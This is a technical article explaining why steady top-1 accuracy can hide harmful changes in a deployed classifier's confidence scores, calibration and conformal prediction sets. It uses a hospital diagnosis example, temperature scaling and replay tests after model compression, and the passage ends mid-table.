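# Is Top-1 Accuracy Enough to Monitor a Deployed Classifier?

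## What a classifier outputs and what accuracy counts

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as a diagnosis for a clinical report or a species for a photograph. Once an organisation deploys a classifier and people or other software act on its output, somebody has to check that it still works. The simplest check is top-1 accuracy, which is the share of recent cases, among those whose true labels have become known, where the model's highest-scoring label was correct. Most classifiers return a score for every label on the list, and users act on those scores too, either by treating them as probabilities or by working from a short list of high-scoring labels.

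Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to sort reports on breathless patients into four diagnoses: pneumonia, heart failure, pulmonary embolism and pneumothorax. A second reader checks any report whose top label scores below 0.8. For every report, the ward doctor also sees a list of the diagnoses that remain plausible. In March an engineer changes a setting in the software that runs the model. The dashboard shows 80% accuracy in both February and April. But many reports that used to score about 0.6 now score above 0.8 and skip the second reader, although the model is right about them no more often than before. The ward doctors' lists are also shorter, and more of them omit the true diagnosis.

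The harm in such a case comes from the predicted probabilities people act on. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give the example of a model that predicts whether in vitro fertilisation will lead to a live birth. If the model strongly overestimates the chance, it gives couples false hope, however well it separates the treatments that succeed from those that fail. Anyone who monitors a classifier needs to know whether steady accuracy rules out this kind of problem.

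### One report, from logits to label

For each input, a neural-network classifier first computes one raw number per label, the logit, which may be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use a version with one extra parameter, the temperature T:

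p(k) = exp(z(k) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

In this formula, z(k) is the logit of label k, and the sum runs over all labels j. At T = 1, the formula is ordinary softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the scores, and as T approaches zero, the top label's score approaches 1. A temperature above 1 brings the scores closer to equal. For one report with the logits 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, the scores are as follows.

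| Diagnosis | Logit | Score at T = 2 | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 2 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Heart failure | 1 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Pneumothorax | −1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |

The label with the highest score is called the argmax, and here it is pneumonia in every column. Its score is the model's confidence. In the hospital's case, the engineer's change amounted to moving from the T = 1 column to the T = 0.5 column, which raised the model's confidence for this report above the 0.8 threshold.

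Top-1 accuracy over n cases is

accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1{argmax for case i = true label of case i}

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they differ. Each case therefore contributes a single yes-or-no fact. If this patient has a pulmonary embolism, the report contributes 0 at any temperature, since dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves their order alone. It would contribute the same 0 if the true diagnosis were heart failure, the runner-up, or pneumothorax, which came last. The confidence and the scores of the other labels drop out of the sum.

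### Confidence as a probability

Someone who reads a confidence of 0.84 as an 84% chance of being right is assuming that the model is calibrated. For a perfectly calibrated model,

P(predicted label = true label | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Guo and colleagues illustrate this with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. If the hospital's February scores were calibrated, the top label was right for about 61 of every 100 reports like the one above. In April the same 61 would be right, but the classifier's confidence in each top label would be 84%.

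Calibration alone does not make a model useful. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a model is perfectly calibrated if it always predicts the overall frequency of the event, whatever the input.

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the cases into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

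ECE = Σ (cases in bin m / n) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Suppose a classifier labels 100 reports. For 50 of them, its average confidence is 0.95 and 45 labels are correct. For the other 50, its average confidence is 0.60 and 35 labels are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.075. Accuracy over all 100 reports is 80%.

The ECE depends on the bins. If all 100 reports go into one bin, the average confidence of 0.775 is only 0.025 from the accuracy, because overconfidence in one half cancels underconfidence in the other. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the binned ECE can never exceed the true calibration error and can fall far below it. In their example, a model predicts a binary event with probabilities that are all very close to one half, although the input determines each outcome. The probabilities differ slightly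 from input to input, so the true error, which compares each distinct probability with the outcomes behind it, is one half. With two bins, the binned ECE is close to zero. A low ECE is therefore weaker evidence of calibration than it looks, and it helps to draw a reliability diagram as well. This diagram plots observed accuracy against confidence, and a calibrated model follows the diagonal.

### Measures for a yes-or-no event

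Medical statisticians usually define the remaining measures for a binary event, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. Here p(i) is the stated probability of the event in case i, and y(i) is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. With more than two labels, an analyst can treat each label in turn as the event and all the other labels as its absence.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between probability and outcome:

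Brier = (1/n) Σ (p(i) − y(i))²

A predicted probability of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A lower Brier score is better, but the score also depends on the event rate. A model that always predicts the event rate r scores r(1 − r), which is 0.25 when half the patients have the event and 0.09 when a tenth do. Brier scores from two periods with different event rates are therefore hard to compare directly.

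Log loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what turned out to be true:

log loss = −(1/n) Σ ln p(true label of case i)

Log loss works for any number of labels. If the patient in the table has a pulmonary embolism, the log loss is about 2.0 at T = 1, where that label scored 0.14, and 3.2 at T = 0.5, where it scored 0.04, but the prediction counts as one error toward accuracy in both cases.

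*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) sorts performance measures by whether a model with wrong probabilities can score well on them. A measure is strictly proper if, in expectation, only the correct probabilities achieve the best value. The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper. Accuracy with a cut-off of 0.5, which is top-1 accuracy when there are two labels, is only semi-proper. No model beats the correct probabilities in expectation, but many incorrect models tie with them. At a cut-off chosen for clinical reasons, such as 0.1, accuracy is improper, which means that a model with wrong probabilities can score better than one with the correct probabilities.

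AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a random case with the event has a higher stated probability than a random case without it:

AUROC = P(p of a case with the event > p of a case without it)

with ties counting as half. Take two patients with pneumonia, at 0.9 and 0.6, and three without, at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs, five are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 is four out of five, or 0.80. Now divide every probability by 100. The AUROC is still 0.83, while accuracy falls to 0.60 because every patient is now below the cut-off. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with a model for ovarian cancer: after such a division, even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery, and the AUROC would not move. A dashboard that tracks AUROC in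 place of accuracy has a different blind spot, and it is just as indifferent to calibration.

The calibration intercept and slope show the direction of an error, which the ECE hides. They come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the predictions, where the log-odds of p is ln(p / (1 − p)):

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of p(i)

Ideally the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, patients with a stated risk of 90% have the event 75% of the time, and those with a stated risk of 10% have it 25% of the time. A stated risk of 50% is still correct. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *Perioperative risk scores* that such a model may give reliable risks for patients in the middle of the risk range. A slope above 1 means the probabilities are not extreme enough.

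Van Calster and colleagues hold the slope at 1 when they estimate the intercept a, so a measures only whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall. A negative value means they are too high. At a = −0.69, the true odds are half the stated odds, so a stated 50% corresponds to a true probability of 33%. The probabilities can still be wrong when both coefficients have their ideal values, because the calibration curve can leave the diagonal in places while the fitted line stays on it.

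### Returning a list of labels

Split conformal prediction provides a rule for where to end the ward's list of plausible diagnoses, and it works with any model, good or bad. The user chooses an acceptable error rate α, here 0.1, so that the list should contain the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe the procedure for softmax scores in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

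1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration data. (The name refers to setting the threshold. The model's probabilities need not be calibrated in the earlier sense.) Let n be 19, which is too few for practice but easy to follow.
2. For each of these cases, compute the nonconformity score of the true label, s = 1 − p(true label). It is high when the model gave the truth a low probability.
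3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With these numbers, 20 × 0.9 gives the 18th smallest of 19. Say it is 0.87.
4. For a new report, compute 1 − p for every label and return each label whose result is at or below the threshold. These labels form the prediction set.

At T = 1, the report in the table has nonconformity scores of 0.39, 0.78, 0.86 and 0.97. The first three are under 0.87, so the doctor sees pneumonia, heart failure and pulmonary embolism. If the hospital had asked for an error rate of 1%, step 3 would have required the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which doesn't exist, so the procedure would have to return all four diagnoses every time.

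The share of cases whose prediction set contains the true label is the coverage. For a new case with input X and true label Y, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(Y is in the prediction set for X) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

where the upper bound also requires that the scores have no ties. With 19 calibration cases the coverage lies between 90% and 95%, and with 999 it lies between 90% and 90.1%.

This follows from ranking the new case's true-label score together with the 19 old ones. If the new case is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it is among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20. The score is at or below the threshold exactly when it is among those 18.

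The precise form of "no different in kind" is exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case have the same joint distribution in whatever order they are listed. This is weaker than the common assumption that cases are independent and identically distributed, because exchangeable cases must all follow the same distribution but may depend on one another. For instance, cases drawn at random without replacement from a finite pool are exchangeable, though each draw affects the next. The argument relies on the exchangeability of the scores, which can fail even if the patients stay the same. After the engineer's change, the report's nonconformity scores are 0.16, 0.89, 0.96 and more than 0.99, but the threshold is still the 0.87 that the hospital computed from the old scores. Only pneumonia remains on the list, and if the patient has a pulmonary embolism, the doctor no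 longer sees it there.

### Coverage and set size

Coverage is an average, so it can hide failures on a particular group. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example in which one group of people makes up 90% of cases and another makes up 10%. If the prediction sets always contain the true label for the first group and never for the second, coverage is still 90%. The guarantee also averages over the draw of the calibration data. With a single sample of 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, long-run coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%, so measured coverage of 89% does not necessarily indicate a fault.

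Good coverage is also easy to get on its own. A system that lists all four diagnoses for every patient has 100% coverage and tells the doctor nothing. This is why Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, judge a set predictor on efficiency as well as coverage. Their basic measure of efficiency is the average set size,

set size = (1/m) Σ (number of labels in the set for case i)

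over m new cases. Three reports with sets of 3, 1 and 2 labels have an average set size of 2. At equal coverage, the smaller average is the more informative. A small average alone proves little: a system that returns only the top label has a set size of 1, and its coverage is its top-1 accuracy, which at the hospital is 80% against a target of 90%.

Set size depends on the model and on the choice of nonconformity score. Angelopoulos and Bates observe that even random noise satisfies the guarantee when used as the score, because the resulting sets, though random, are large enough to contain the true label as often as required. The score 1 − p gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy groups too often. Adaptive prediction sets instead score a candidate label by adding up the softmax scores from the top label down to and including the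 candidate. For pulmonary embolism in the T = 1 column, that is 0.61 + 0.22 + 0.14 = 0.97.

Ideally the sets are small for easy inputs and larger for hard ones. But both scores use softmax outputs, and Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* that softmax's faults therefore affect the sets too, so a hard input that happens to get a high confidence also gets a misleadingly small set. Average set size and overall coverage would not reveal this unless someone broke them down by type of case.

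When monitoring the classifier, the hospital can compute set size as soon as the lists appear on the ward, but it can compute coverage only after the true diagnoses are known.

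## How output scores can change without changing accuracy

Whether a change in the scores matters depends on how people and software use them. At the hospital, a records clerk files each report under its top diagnosis and doesn't need the scores. A manager adds up the week's pulmonary embolism scores to forecast demand for CT scans, and needs them to be accurate probabilities. The second reader's cut-off is 0.8, so a fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.81 has no effect, but a fall from 0.80 to 0.79 does. The ward doctor uses the prediction set, which depends on the score of every diagnosis and on the threshold.

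### When accuracy is the right measure

Suppose the clerk were the only user, and each misfiled report took two minutes to refile, whichever diagnoses were involved. Then

average cost per report = cost of one error × (1 − accuracy)

At 80% accuracy, 1,000 reports take the clerk 400 minutes. The scores do not appear in the formula, so a change in them can increase this time only if it also lowers accuracy. For a use like this, accuracy measures what the organisation cares about, and investigating a calibration alarm would waste time.

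The labelled cases have to be representative. With a random sample of 1,000 reports, the hospital can estimate an accuracy of 80% to within about 2.5 percentage points. But if it learns the true diagnosis only for reports that go to the second reader, its sample consists of low-confidence reports, and the engineer's change in March changed which reports counted as low-confidence.

For accuracy to track harm, the errors must also be equally harmful. Suppose that in every 1,000 reports the model misses 40 more pulmonary embolisms and 40 fewer pneumonias than before. Accuracy stays the same, but if a missed embolism does ten times the harm of a missed pneumonia, the total harm rises by the equivalent of 360 missed pneumonias. The hospital could detect this without looking at the scores by tracking accuracy separately for each true diagnosis.

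### Flips that cancel

That example shows one way for accuracy to stay flat while the model changes. A flip is a case whose top label differs between two versions of a model, and flips in opposite directions cancel:

change in accuracy = (wrong-to-right flips − right-to-wrong flips) / n

Suppose the old version is right on 800 of 1,000 reports. The new version gets 40 of those wrong but gets 40 of the other 200 right. Accuracy stays at 80%, although those 80 reports have a different top diagnosis. Any reports that change from one wrong diagnosis to another would add to the 80 without affecting accuracy.

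Such a neat balance does occur, although it looks unlikely. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed language models and their originals. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, and in 128 of those the compressed model got different items right from the original. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which proposed flips as a measure of how far compression changes a language model, describes this balance as puzzling. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a random change to a wrong answer has only a one in three chance of making it right. If the hospital's answers changed at random, 120 of the 200 wrong answers would have to change to produce 40 right ones, while only 5% of the right answers changed. Fewer changes are enough if most errors are close calls between the true diagnosis and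 one other, because a small disturbance then tends to switch the answer to the true diagnosis.

Flips that cancel out are harmless to the clerk, since the refiling still takes 400 minutes. Anyone who does care about them needs to run both versions on the same cases, because a dashboard that compares February's patients with April's cannot count flips.

### A change that moves no label

At the hospital, no predicted label changed, because changing the temperature keeps the logits in the same order. Softmax also keeps that order, because the exponential function is increasing and every label's exponential is divided by the same sum. So if z(i) > z(j), then p(i) > p(j). Since this is true of every pair of labels, the whole ranking stays the same, and so do top-1 accuracy and top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the true label is among the k highest-scoring ones. This holds for each report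 separately, so accuracy would not change even if the temperature varied from report to report.

The standard reference is the 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, who used temperature scaling to correct overconfident networks. The method leaves the trained network unchanged and picks the single value of T that minimises log loss on held-out labelled cases. On one image classifier, it cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% without affecting accuracy. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who used it to test whether probabilities for a yes-or-no event vary too much or too little. For two labels, temperature scaling is closely related to the calibration slope. If the intercept is 0 and the slope is 0.5, a temperature of 2 corrects the probabilities.

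Mattei and Loureiro also prove that any linear recalibration that never changes the top label, whatever the logits, has the same effect as a temperature. A linear recalibration multiplies the vector of logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each entry. One that never changes the top label may also add the same number to every logit, but softmax cancels this. Some nonlinear maps change the scores a great deal while keeping all the labels in the same order.

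Refitting the temperature cannot lower accuracy, but it can make a model overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro point out that this can happen when the model makes no errors on the labelled cases used for the fit. Log loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the fitting software pushes the temperature as low as it can. A model with 95% accuracy has about a 36% chance of classifying all of 20 random cases correctly. After a refit on such a sample, it would give almost every prediction a confidence near 1, and its accuracy would still be 95%. A simple safeguard is to forbid the fit from going below T = 1, so that refitting can only make the model less confident.

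Changing the temperature preserves the order of labels within each case, but it can change how cases rank by confidence. Suppose two reports each have three possible labels, with logits of 1, 0 and −10 for the first and 1.6, 0 and 0 for the second. At T = 1, their confidences are 0.73 and 0.71. At T = 0.5, they are 0.88 and 0.92, so the second report now ranks higher. A hospital that sent its least confident tenth of reports to the second reader, with no fixed cut-off, could therefore check different patients after a temperature change. This cannot happen with two labels, because confidence then depends only on the gap between the two logits.

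### Three labels at three temperatures

Suppose a classifier has three labels, A, B and C, and gives every case the logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature T = 1, softmax turns these into 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Assume these are also the true frequencies, so that of every 1,000 cases, 665 are A, 245 are B and 90 are C. The model is then perfectly calibrated at T = 1. The software includes a label in the prediction set if its nonconformity score, 1 − p, is at most 0.85, or equivalently if its softmax score p is at least 0.15. This threshold stays fixed when the temperature changes.

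| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of A, B, C | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 |
| Top label | A | A | A |
| Accuracy | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | +0.202 | 0 | −0.159 |
| Log loss | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 1 − p for A, B, C | 0.133, 0.883, 0.984 | 0.335, 0.755, 0.910 | 0.494, 0.693, 0.814 |
| Prediction set | A | A, B | A, B, C |
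| Coverage | 0.665 | 0.910 | 1 |

Accuracy is 0.665 in every column because the model always answers A, and A is the true label in 66.5% of cases. Almost everything else changes with T. At T = 0.5 the set no longer includes B, so it misses the 24.5% of cases in which B is the true label. At T = 2 the set contains every label, so it rules none out. Adding up the scores for C to estimate the number of C cases gives 16 per 1,000 at T = 0.5 and 186 at T = 2, but the true number is 90. A rule that orders a further test whenever B scores at least 0.2 would order one for every case at T = 1 and for none at T = 0.5.

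*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed models, measures such a change by the answer shift. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new scores, averaged over cases. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 gives an answer shift of (0.202 + 0.127 + 0.074) / 2, or about 0.20, although no label changes.

As at the hospital, coverage falls because the old threshold is kept. With plenty of new calibration data and a 90% target, refitting would move the threshold to 0.883 at T = 0.5 and to 0.693 at T = 2. In both cases the set would be A and B, with coverage of 0.910. Refitting restores both coverage and set size here because all the cases are alike. On real data it restores coverage but not always set size. In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, Dabah and Tirer (2024) refitted the threshold after temperature scaling and found that sets based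 on 1 − p barely changed, while adaptive prediction sets grew from 5.31 to 9.14 labels on one image classifier.

The constant accuracy in the table also depends on the software returning the highest-scoring label. Language models often draw an answer at random in proportion to the scores instead, and someone may use one as a classifier in that way. Accuracy would then change with the temperature. In this example, the drawn answer would be right 61% of the time at T = 0.5, 51% at T = 1 and 43% at T = 2, so accuracy would be highest at T = 0.5, where the model is overconfident.

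### Mean confidence and calibration error

With one confidence value for all cases, the ECE in the table is simply the distance between confidence and accuracy. In general that distance is a lower limit. Write w(m) for the share of cases in bin m. Then

ECE = Σ w(m) × |accuracy(m) − confidence(m)|
≥ |Σ w(m) × (accuracy(m) − confidence(m))|
= |overall accuracy − mean confidence|

The middle step is the triangle inequality, since gaps of opposite sign can cancel only in the second line. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) proves the same result for calibration error without bins.

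Steady accuracy is more informative alongside mean confidence, because ECE is at least the gap between the two. Suppose the hospital's ECE was 0.03 in February, and by April mean confidence has risen by 0.15 at the same accuracy. Mean confidence was within 0.03 of accuracy in February, so in April it must be at least 0.12 away, and the ECE must be at least 0.12. Monitors that track mean confidence before labels arrive use the same reasoning, but they have to assume that accuracy has not changed.

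ECE can be high even when mean confidence equals accuracy. Suppose half the reports have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 70%, and the other half have a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 90%. Mean confidence and overall accuracy are both 0.8, so a dashboard showing them side by side would show no problem, but the ECE is 0.2. The hospital's rule would send the second reader the half that the model mostly gets right and let through the half with three times as many errors.

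### The same calibration and a different workload

A dashboard that shows accuracy, mean confidence and expected calibration error (ECE) could still miss a change that matters to some users. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.8 on every report and is right on 80% of them. After an update, it has a confidence of 0.6 on half the reports and 1.0 on the other half, and it is right on 60% of the first half and all of the second. Accuracy is still 80%, mean confidence is still 0.8, and the model is still perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is still zero.

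If the hospital acts automatically on every report with a confidence of at least 0.7 and sends the rest to a person, it automates all 1,000 reports before the update, including 200 that the classifier mislabels. After the update it automates 500, all labeled correctly, and a person has to read the other 500, which include all 200 errors. The new scores are better predictions because they separate the reliable answers from the doubtful ones, and the Brier score, computed on whether the top label is right, improves from 0.16 to 0.12. But if the hospital has staff to read only 50 reports, the update creates a backlog of 450.

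The reverse update would be more dangerous and easier to overlook. The queue for human review would empty, 200 errors per 1,000 cases would pass without human review, and accuracy, mean confidence and ECE would again stay the same. To notice either update, the hospital has to monitor the spread of the confidences or the share of cases on each side of the cut-off.

### What steady accuracy does limit

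Accuracy still limits how far coverage can fall. A prediction set based on 1 − p adds labels in order of their scores, starting with the highest, so any set with at least one label contains the top label. If no set is empty, every case the model gets right is covered at any temperature. Dabah and Tirer likewise conclude that temperature affects coverage only through cases the model gets wrong. In the three-label example, coverage fell to 0.665, which is the accuracy, and it could fall no further unless some sets became empty. At the hospital, the minimum coverage is 80%, so up to 200 patients in every 1,000 could have a list without the true diagnosis, while the hospital had planned for no more than 100.

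Accuracy also limits how small the sets can be. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *C-Adapter*, derive a lower bound from top-k accuracy. With coverage of at least 1 − α,

average set size ≥ (k + 1)(1 − α) − k × (top-k accuracy), if top-k accuracy is at most 1 − α

and otherwise average set size ≥ 1 − α. The argument again relies on sets that fill up in order of score. If the true label is among the top k, a set of one label may be enough to cover it. If the true label ranks lower, the set needs at least k + 1 labels to reach it. To get the smallest possible average, one covers all the easy cases with one label each, covers just enough hard cases with k + 1 labels to reach the target, and leaves the remaining sets empty. For the hospital, with k = 1, an accuracy of 80% and a 90% target, this comes to 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.0 label per report. If the hospital insists on at least one label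 in every set, the figure rises to 1.1.

The bound is loose. Dabah and Tirer report a classifier with 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. At a 90% target, the bound is 1.02 labels, while the actual average set sizes were 1.95 with 1 − p and 6.34 with adaptive prediction sets. Even top-k accuracy for every k does not determine the average set size. Liu and colleagues add a small layer after a trained classifier that changes the values of the logits but not their order, so every top-k accuracy stays the same. On ImageNet, this layer cut the average adaptive prediction set from 9.21 labels to 2.86.

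Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2024), in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, give an exact expression that explains why so much room remains:

expected set size = ∫ P(threshold ≥ r) × d(r) dr

Here r ranges over all possible nonconformity scores, and d(r) measures how densely the labels' scores lie at r, summed over all labels. The formula depends on the whole distribution of scores, including those of labels ranked below first.

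The limits become tight when accuracy is well above the coverage target, because the top label alone is then correct often enough to meet the target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images with ten labels, Dabah and Tirer's classifiers were right about 95% of the time. With a 90% target, their average set sizes stayed between 0.91 and 1.13 for all three nonconformity scores they tried, before and after temperature scaling. An average below 1 means that some sets were empty. In *How Nonconformity Functions and Difficulty of Datasets Impact the Efficiency of Conformal Classifiers*, Aleksandrova and Chertov (2021) compared eight types of classifier on 16 datasets and also found that the choice of score made no difference when accuracy was very good. They found that higher accuracy goes with a higher share of one-label sets that contain the true label. Average set size therefore adds little information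 beyond accuracy when accuracy is well above the target, but this does not apply to the hospital's model, which is 10 points below its target.

A stronger guarantee is available to someone who can measure how far the scores themselves have moved. Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026), in *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*, consider a change to a model that moves every nonconformity score by less than ε, followed by a refit of the threshold on the same calibration cases. The threshold is one of the sorted calibration scores, so it moves by at most ε as well. A label in the new set must therefore have had an old score no higher than the old threshold plus 2ε. Only labels whose old scores lay in that narrow band can be new arrivals. If each label's score has a density of at most M in the band, then

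increase in average set size ≤ 2 × M × (number of labels) × ε

With four diagnoses, M = 2 and ε = 0.01, the lists grow by at most 0.16 labels on average. The engineer's change moved the pneumonia score of the report in the first table by 0.23. For an ε of that size, the bound is 3.7 labels, which barely limits the growth of a list that can hold only four. Shihab and colleagues call the condition sufficient but not tight, since a large change in a single score is enough to violate it.

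Small score changes also limit how much accuracy can change. If the top label leads the runner-up by more than 2ε and every score moves by less than ε, the top label stays the same. With ε = 0.01, only cases whose top two scores are within 0.02 of each other can change labels, so accuracy can change by no more than the share of such cases. Constant accuracy does not similarly limit score changes. In the three-label example, accuracy stays at 0.665 as T approaches zero, while A's score approaches 1 and the scores of B and C approach 0.

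## Checking a model after it is compressed, fine-tuned or served differently

When a hospital changes its model, it can run the old and new versions on the same cases, so any difference must come from the model or the software around it. This is called a replay test. The hospital can't make the same comparison when its patients change, because the earlier and later cases are different. A team should run a replay test after quantization (storing the model's numbers in fewer bits), pruning (setting weights to zero or removing whole layers) or fine-tuning (further training on new examples). It should also run one after changing the temperature, prompt, software library or chip.

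### The replay test

1. Freeze a set of labelled cases that resemble current use and that nobody has used to train, compress or tune either version. Split it at random into a fitting half and a test half.
2. Run the old version through the same software that users rely on, and save the score of every label. Then run it again. Any difference between the two runs is noise.
3. Run the new version with the exact settings it will have in service.
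4. On the test half, compare accuracy, flips in each direction, mean confidence and ECE.
5. Keep the old threshold and measure the new version's coverage on the test half. Users would get this coverage if nobody updated the threshold.
6. Fit a new threshold on the fitting half, then measure coverage and average set size on the test half. Compare the set size with that of the old version under its own threshold.

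Steps 5 and 6 distinguish two faults. If coverage drops in step 5 but the sets are as small as before in step 6, the threshold was out of date. If the sets have grown in step 6, the new version is worse at separating plausible labels from implausible ones. In the three-label example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cause no flips in step 4, reduce coverage to 0.665 in step 5 and allow a full recovery in step 6.

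Replaying the same cases also makes the accuracy comparison more precise. If b cases flip from wrong to right, c flip from right to wrong, and b and c are similar,

standard error of the change ≈ √(b + c) / n

If 40 of 1,000 test reports flip from right to wrong and another 40 flip from wrong to right, the standard error of the change in accuracy is 0.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 1.8 points either way. With two separate samples of 1,000 patients and 80% accuracy in each, the interval would be 3.5 points either way.

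The team can't use the fitting half until the new version is final. Shihab and colleagues stress that the coverage guarantee holds for any compressed model, however crude, as long as the team makes every choice about it before looking at those cases. In their experiments, they used separate sets for pruning, choosing settings, fitting the threshold and final testing. If the team later changes the weights, prompt, temperature or label wording, it has to fit the threshold again.

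A simple identity helps to catch mistakes in the test software:

average set size = coverage + average number of wrong labels in the set

With K possible labels, a set can contain at most K − 1 wrong labels, so the average set size cannot exceed coverage + K − 1. Shihab and colleagues withdrew some of their early results after finding coverage below 1 for sets that contained every label, which is impossible.

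### Old thresholds under new serving settings

The largest set of results for step 5 comes from Doula and Mühlhäuser's *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026). They used eight small language models (up to about 7 billion parameters) as classifiers, scoring each candidate answer by the probability the model assigned to its text. The four benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (exam questions with up to ten options), CommonsenseQA (everyday questions with five options), DBpedia-14 (sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories) and MobileActions (choosing the phone function a request calls for).

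They ran each model in 12 configurations, combining three number formats (16-bit floating point, 8-bit integers and a 4-bit format called nf4) with temperatures of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. For each configuration, they tried a matched threshold, fitted in that configuration, and 11 mismatched ones, fitted in the others. The trained model and the question pool stayed the same throughout. The nonconformity score was 1 − p and the coverage target was 90%. Average coverage over the eight models, deployed in nf4 at T = 0.5, was as follows.

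| Benchmark | Matched threshold | Average over mismatched thresholds | Worst mismatched threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

On MMLU-Pro, lists meant to omit the right answer one time in ten omitted it about half the time in the worst case. The lists also shrank, from an average of 7.1 options with the matched threshold to 4.0 across the mismatched thresholds and 2.6 in the worst case. Someone who monitored only list length could mistake this failure for an improvement.

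The cause is probably the same as at the hospital, where a threshold chosen on flatter scores was applied to sharpened ones. A temperature of 0.5 was the sharpest setting in the study, and nine of the 11 mismatched thresholds came from higher temperatures.

The direction can reverse on easy tasks. On DBpedia-14, Qwen2.5-7B needed an average of less than one label per set to reach 90% coverage, because its top label was nearly always right. At T = 0.5, mismatched thresholds gave it an average coverage of 0.946, above the target. But when Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the nf4 format and averaged over all four deployment temperatures, the worst thresholds gave it a coverage of 0.220 and 0.222 labels per set, so more than three-quarters of the sets must have been empty. This is probably because a threshold fitted to sharp scores admits only labels with very high confidence, and at a higher temperature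 even the correct top label falls short. Accuracy gave no protection here because it limits how far coverage can fall only when no set is empty.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either the temperature or the number format is enough to cause problems, but their evidence is much stronger for temperature. For any deployed configuration, just two of the 11 mismatched thresholds differ only in number format, so the averages mostly reflect temperature differences.

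Changing the nonconformity score did not remove the problem. With adaptive prediction sets, coverage on MMLU-Pro averaged 0.73 across mismatched thresholds and was 0.58 in the worst case. A variant that adds a small penalty for lower-ranked labels did better, averaging 0.88 with a worst case of 0.79. This may be because a label's rank is less sensitive to temperature than its score.

### Whether accuracy stayed constant in that study

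Doula and Mühlhäuser report coverage and set size for these configurations, but not accuracy. Changing the number format can change the top label. In their setup, changing the temperature can also change it, because they applied the temperature to the model's scores for individual tokens (words or word fragments). They then averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each candidate label and applied softmax to those averages.

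The order of the labels can change only if some labels are longer than one token, because single-token labels all compete in the same softmax. Suppose a language model gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.40 as the first token, "heart" 0.35 and one other token 0.25. After "heart", it gives "failure" and "attack" 0.5 each. Averaging log-probabilities amounts to taking a geometric mean, so before the final softmax "pneumonia" scores 0.40 and "heart failure" scores √(0.35 × 0.5) ≈ 0.42.

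| Label | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Heart failure | √(0.35 × 0.50) = 0.42 | √(0.36 × 0.50) = 0.42 |

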